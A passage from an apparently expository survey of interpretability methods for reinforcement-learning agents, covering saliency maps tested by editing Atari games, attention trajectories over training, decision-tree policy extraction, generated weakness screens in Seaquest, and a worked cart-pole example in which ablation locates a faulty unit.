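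The three works on internal activity all study Atari-playing DQNs, and two of them are the t-SNE studies by Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and their colleagues. The survey has no category for ablation or for editing activations. This is partly because it stops before most of the work on Sokoban players and robot policies, and because its search terms, such as "explainable" and "transparent", could easily miss papers written for neuroscientists.

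Tests of explanations of RL agents are uncommon. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as directly about the topic, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and 55 include a user study.

### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims across 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could refute that.

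One recommendation is to state claims based on saliency in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The experimenter can then change the objects and check whether the saliency and behaviour change as expected.

Blurring pixels is a poor way to do this because it produces screens the game could never show, the same problem as setting a unit to a value it never takes. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which an experimenter can change the game's state and let the program redraw the screen. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and tested three claims with three kinds of saliency map.

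The first claim, inferred from the saliency of tunnels in the wall, was that the Breakout agent aims at them. If it does, the saliency should follow a tunnel when the bricks move sideways. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the saliency weakened on a move to the left and strengthened on a move to the right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. This is evidence against the agent having a general rule of aiming at tunnels, but the test measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may have learned to aim only at tunnels on one side, in which case the saliency maps were accurate and the human interpretation was too broad.

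The second test, in Amidar, did measure performance. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent uses the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from about 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but hardly affected the score's saliency. The saliency maps had correctly identified the score as an input that matters, but didn't show how the agent uses it.

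The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. Atrey and colleagues report no substantial correlation between distance and saliency in 1,000 frames of play. That is a little too strong, because one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.275. But when the researchers moved that enemy nearer and farther themselves, the correlation was only −0.03, so distance probably wasn't the cause.

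They conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't establish them. Work on image classifiers supports this caution. Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment in which many saliency methods gave nearly the same map after the network's weights were randomly reset. Some maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

### Following saliency through training

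Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to these criticisms in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and repeat this throughout training. Since the inputs stay the same, any change in an object's share of the saliency must come from changes in the network's weights. They then compare these shares with the agents' behaviour.

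Ten agents were trained to play Breakout with each of four algorithms. Agents trained with DQN and a variant of it ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for those trained with the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the bricks made the DQN and DQN-variant agents fail almost completely but hardly affected the others. As a control, changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on agents trained with any of the four algorithms.

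Atrey and colleagues asked for this kind of test, and the saliency passed it. But the test compares two pairs of algorithms that differ in many other ways, including how they store and reuse past experience. The evidence would be more convincing if, among agents trained with the same algorithm, those with more saliency on the bricks also lost more performance when the colour changed.

A second experiment used a custom Pong game with two balls. In each of 100 trials per agent, the agent could reach only one ball, and it usually went for the one with more saliency. Reward could explain both the higher saliency and the choice of ball. A more useful finding is that agents trained with a worthless second ball still gave it some saliency and sometimes chased it, which would not be apparent from their scores.

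The third experiment is harder to interpret. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and its network relied more on joint position than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. As expected, agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons, but they also performed far worse, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for agents trained with fixed buttons. The difference in saliency could therefore reflect the difference in skill. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would test for memorisation directly.

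### Rules that imitate the agent

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a widely cited way to turn a network into a decision tree. The network plays first, and a tree learns to copy its choices. Then the tree plays, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached, and a new tree learns from all the examples so far. Each state $s$ gets a weight of

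$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the network can expect from that state and $Q(s,a)$ the return if it takes action $a$ first. If the pole is close to falling, these might be 100 and 5 for the worst action, giving a weight of 95. If the pole is upright and a mistake costs little, they might be 100 and 98, giving a weight of 2. The tree therefore concentrates on the decisions that matter.

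The resulting tree earned a perfect return on cart-pole. Using an approximation of the physics, Bastani and colleagues also proved that the pole always returns to balance within a certain region around the upright position, which would be very hard to prove about a network. Analyzing the tree for a simplified Pong, they found a case in which it would lose, and they fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer.

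These proofs apply to the tree, not to the network it copied. Bastani and colleagues want to use the tree in place of the network, so this doesn't affect them. It is a problem for an engineer who keeps the network and uses the tree to explain it, because two controllers can earn the same return by different rules.

### Summaries that find weak spots

Behaviour summaries often select moments by a similar measure of how much the choice of action matters. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) generated such moments instead. They trained a second network to produce realistic game screens, then searched for screens to which the agent assigned extreme values.

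In Seaquest, researchers looked for screens on which the agent rated a given action highly. Whichever action they chose, many of the screens showed a submarine almost out of oxygen, when the only sensible move is to surface. They inferred that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air. When they watched it play, suffocation was indeed its main cause of death. They made this prediction, which could have failed, without identifying any individual units in the network.

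### A controller that drops its pole

The methods are easiest to compare on one faulty agent. *MoËT* (2019) describes a cart-pole task in which the agent receives the cart's position $x$ and speed, and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular speed $\omega$, then pushes the cart left or right at each step. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

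Suppose an agent usually succeeds but sometimes drops the pole. Unknown to the engineer, its network calculates

$$s=\theta+0.1\,\omega-0.3\max(0,\,x-1)$$

and pushes right if $s$ is positive and left if it is negative. The last term comes from one ReLU unit, which is active only when the cart is more than 1 unit to the right of centre. The unit favours a push back towards the middle. This is a mistake when the pole leans right, because the cart has to move right to get back under it. The farther right the cart goes, the more lean the agent tolerates, until the pole passes 12°.

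Shortly before a failure, $x$ is 1.5, $\theta$ is 0.10 radians and $\omega$ is 0.2, so $s=0.10+0.02-0.15=-0.03$ and the agent pushes the wrong way.

Saliency methods measure each input's importance by the gradient of $s$, which is 1 for the angle, 0.1 for the angular speed and −0.3 for the position, so the angle looks most important. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input, which gives 0.10, 0.02 and −0.45, so the position looks most important. The engineer learns that position has some influence, but not that this influence begins at $x=1$.

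A surrogate tree might contain the rule "if the cart is beyond 1.2 and the pole leans right by less than 0.06, push left". An engineer could spot the error immediately. But if the agent rarely visits the right side, the tree may have too few examples to learn the rule. The tree might also use the cart's speed instead of its position, if the cart is usually moving fast when it gets there.

A behaviour summary would use a few clips to show that the pole always falls to the right, with the cart on the right. The engineer would then know when the agent is unsafe, but not whether it is trying to avoid the end of the rail or misjudging the pole's angle.

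Recording the network's activations reveals a unit that is active before every failure and silent in most successful episodes. On this evidence alone, the unit's activity could be a harmless by-product of the cart's position. Clamping the unit to zero while replaying the same observation changes $s$ from −0.03 to 0.12, and the agent pushes right. Zero is the unit's usual value, so the ablation is unlikely to disturb the network in some other way. If the agent then stops dropping the pole in closed loop, the engineer has found the faulty part. The test doesn't explain why training produced that part, and the repaired agent still has nothing to stop the cart from drifting off the rail.

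In a real network, the fault would probably be spread over many units, and finding them could take thousands of runs. It would make sense to watch the clips first, use them to decide which situations to record, and use ablation only to locate the fault in the network.

### When the outside view is enough

Summaries, surrogate trees and some saliency methods need only the agent's inputs and outputs. They usually take less work than searching the network, they work with many kinds of agent, and people without technical training can use some of them. In a user study with 20 participants, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that people answered questions about a team of agents better with a new kind of summary than with a simpler one, in about the same time. But an explanation that looks clear may not help. Leavitt and Morcos cite two studies in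 which saliency maps improved people's predictions of an image model's answers only slightly or not at all.

Changing the environment can also expose a bad strategy without access to the network, as it did with the Pong agents that rely on the opponent's paddle. This is often the best test when the only question is whether an agent depends on some feature of its surroundings.

Behavioural evidence covers only the situations someone has tried. For example, the faulty cart-pole agent and a copy without the faulty unit behave identically as long as the cart stays to the left of $x=1$, so clips, trees and saliency maps from that region would be the same for both.

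Recording and ablation would not reveal the fault there either, because the unit is inactive. An engineer with access to the network could still notice the unit's weights, or activate the unit and see the agent push left for no good reason. This is hardly worth doing for cart-pole, where it is easy to start the cart at every position on the rail. But nobody can test a robot that uses a camera on every possible image, and inspecting its network may be the only way to learn which images to test.
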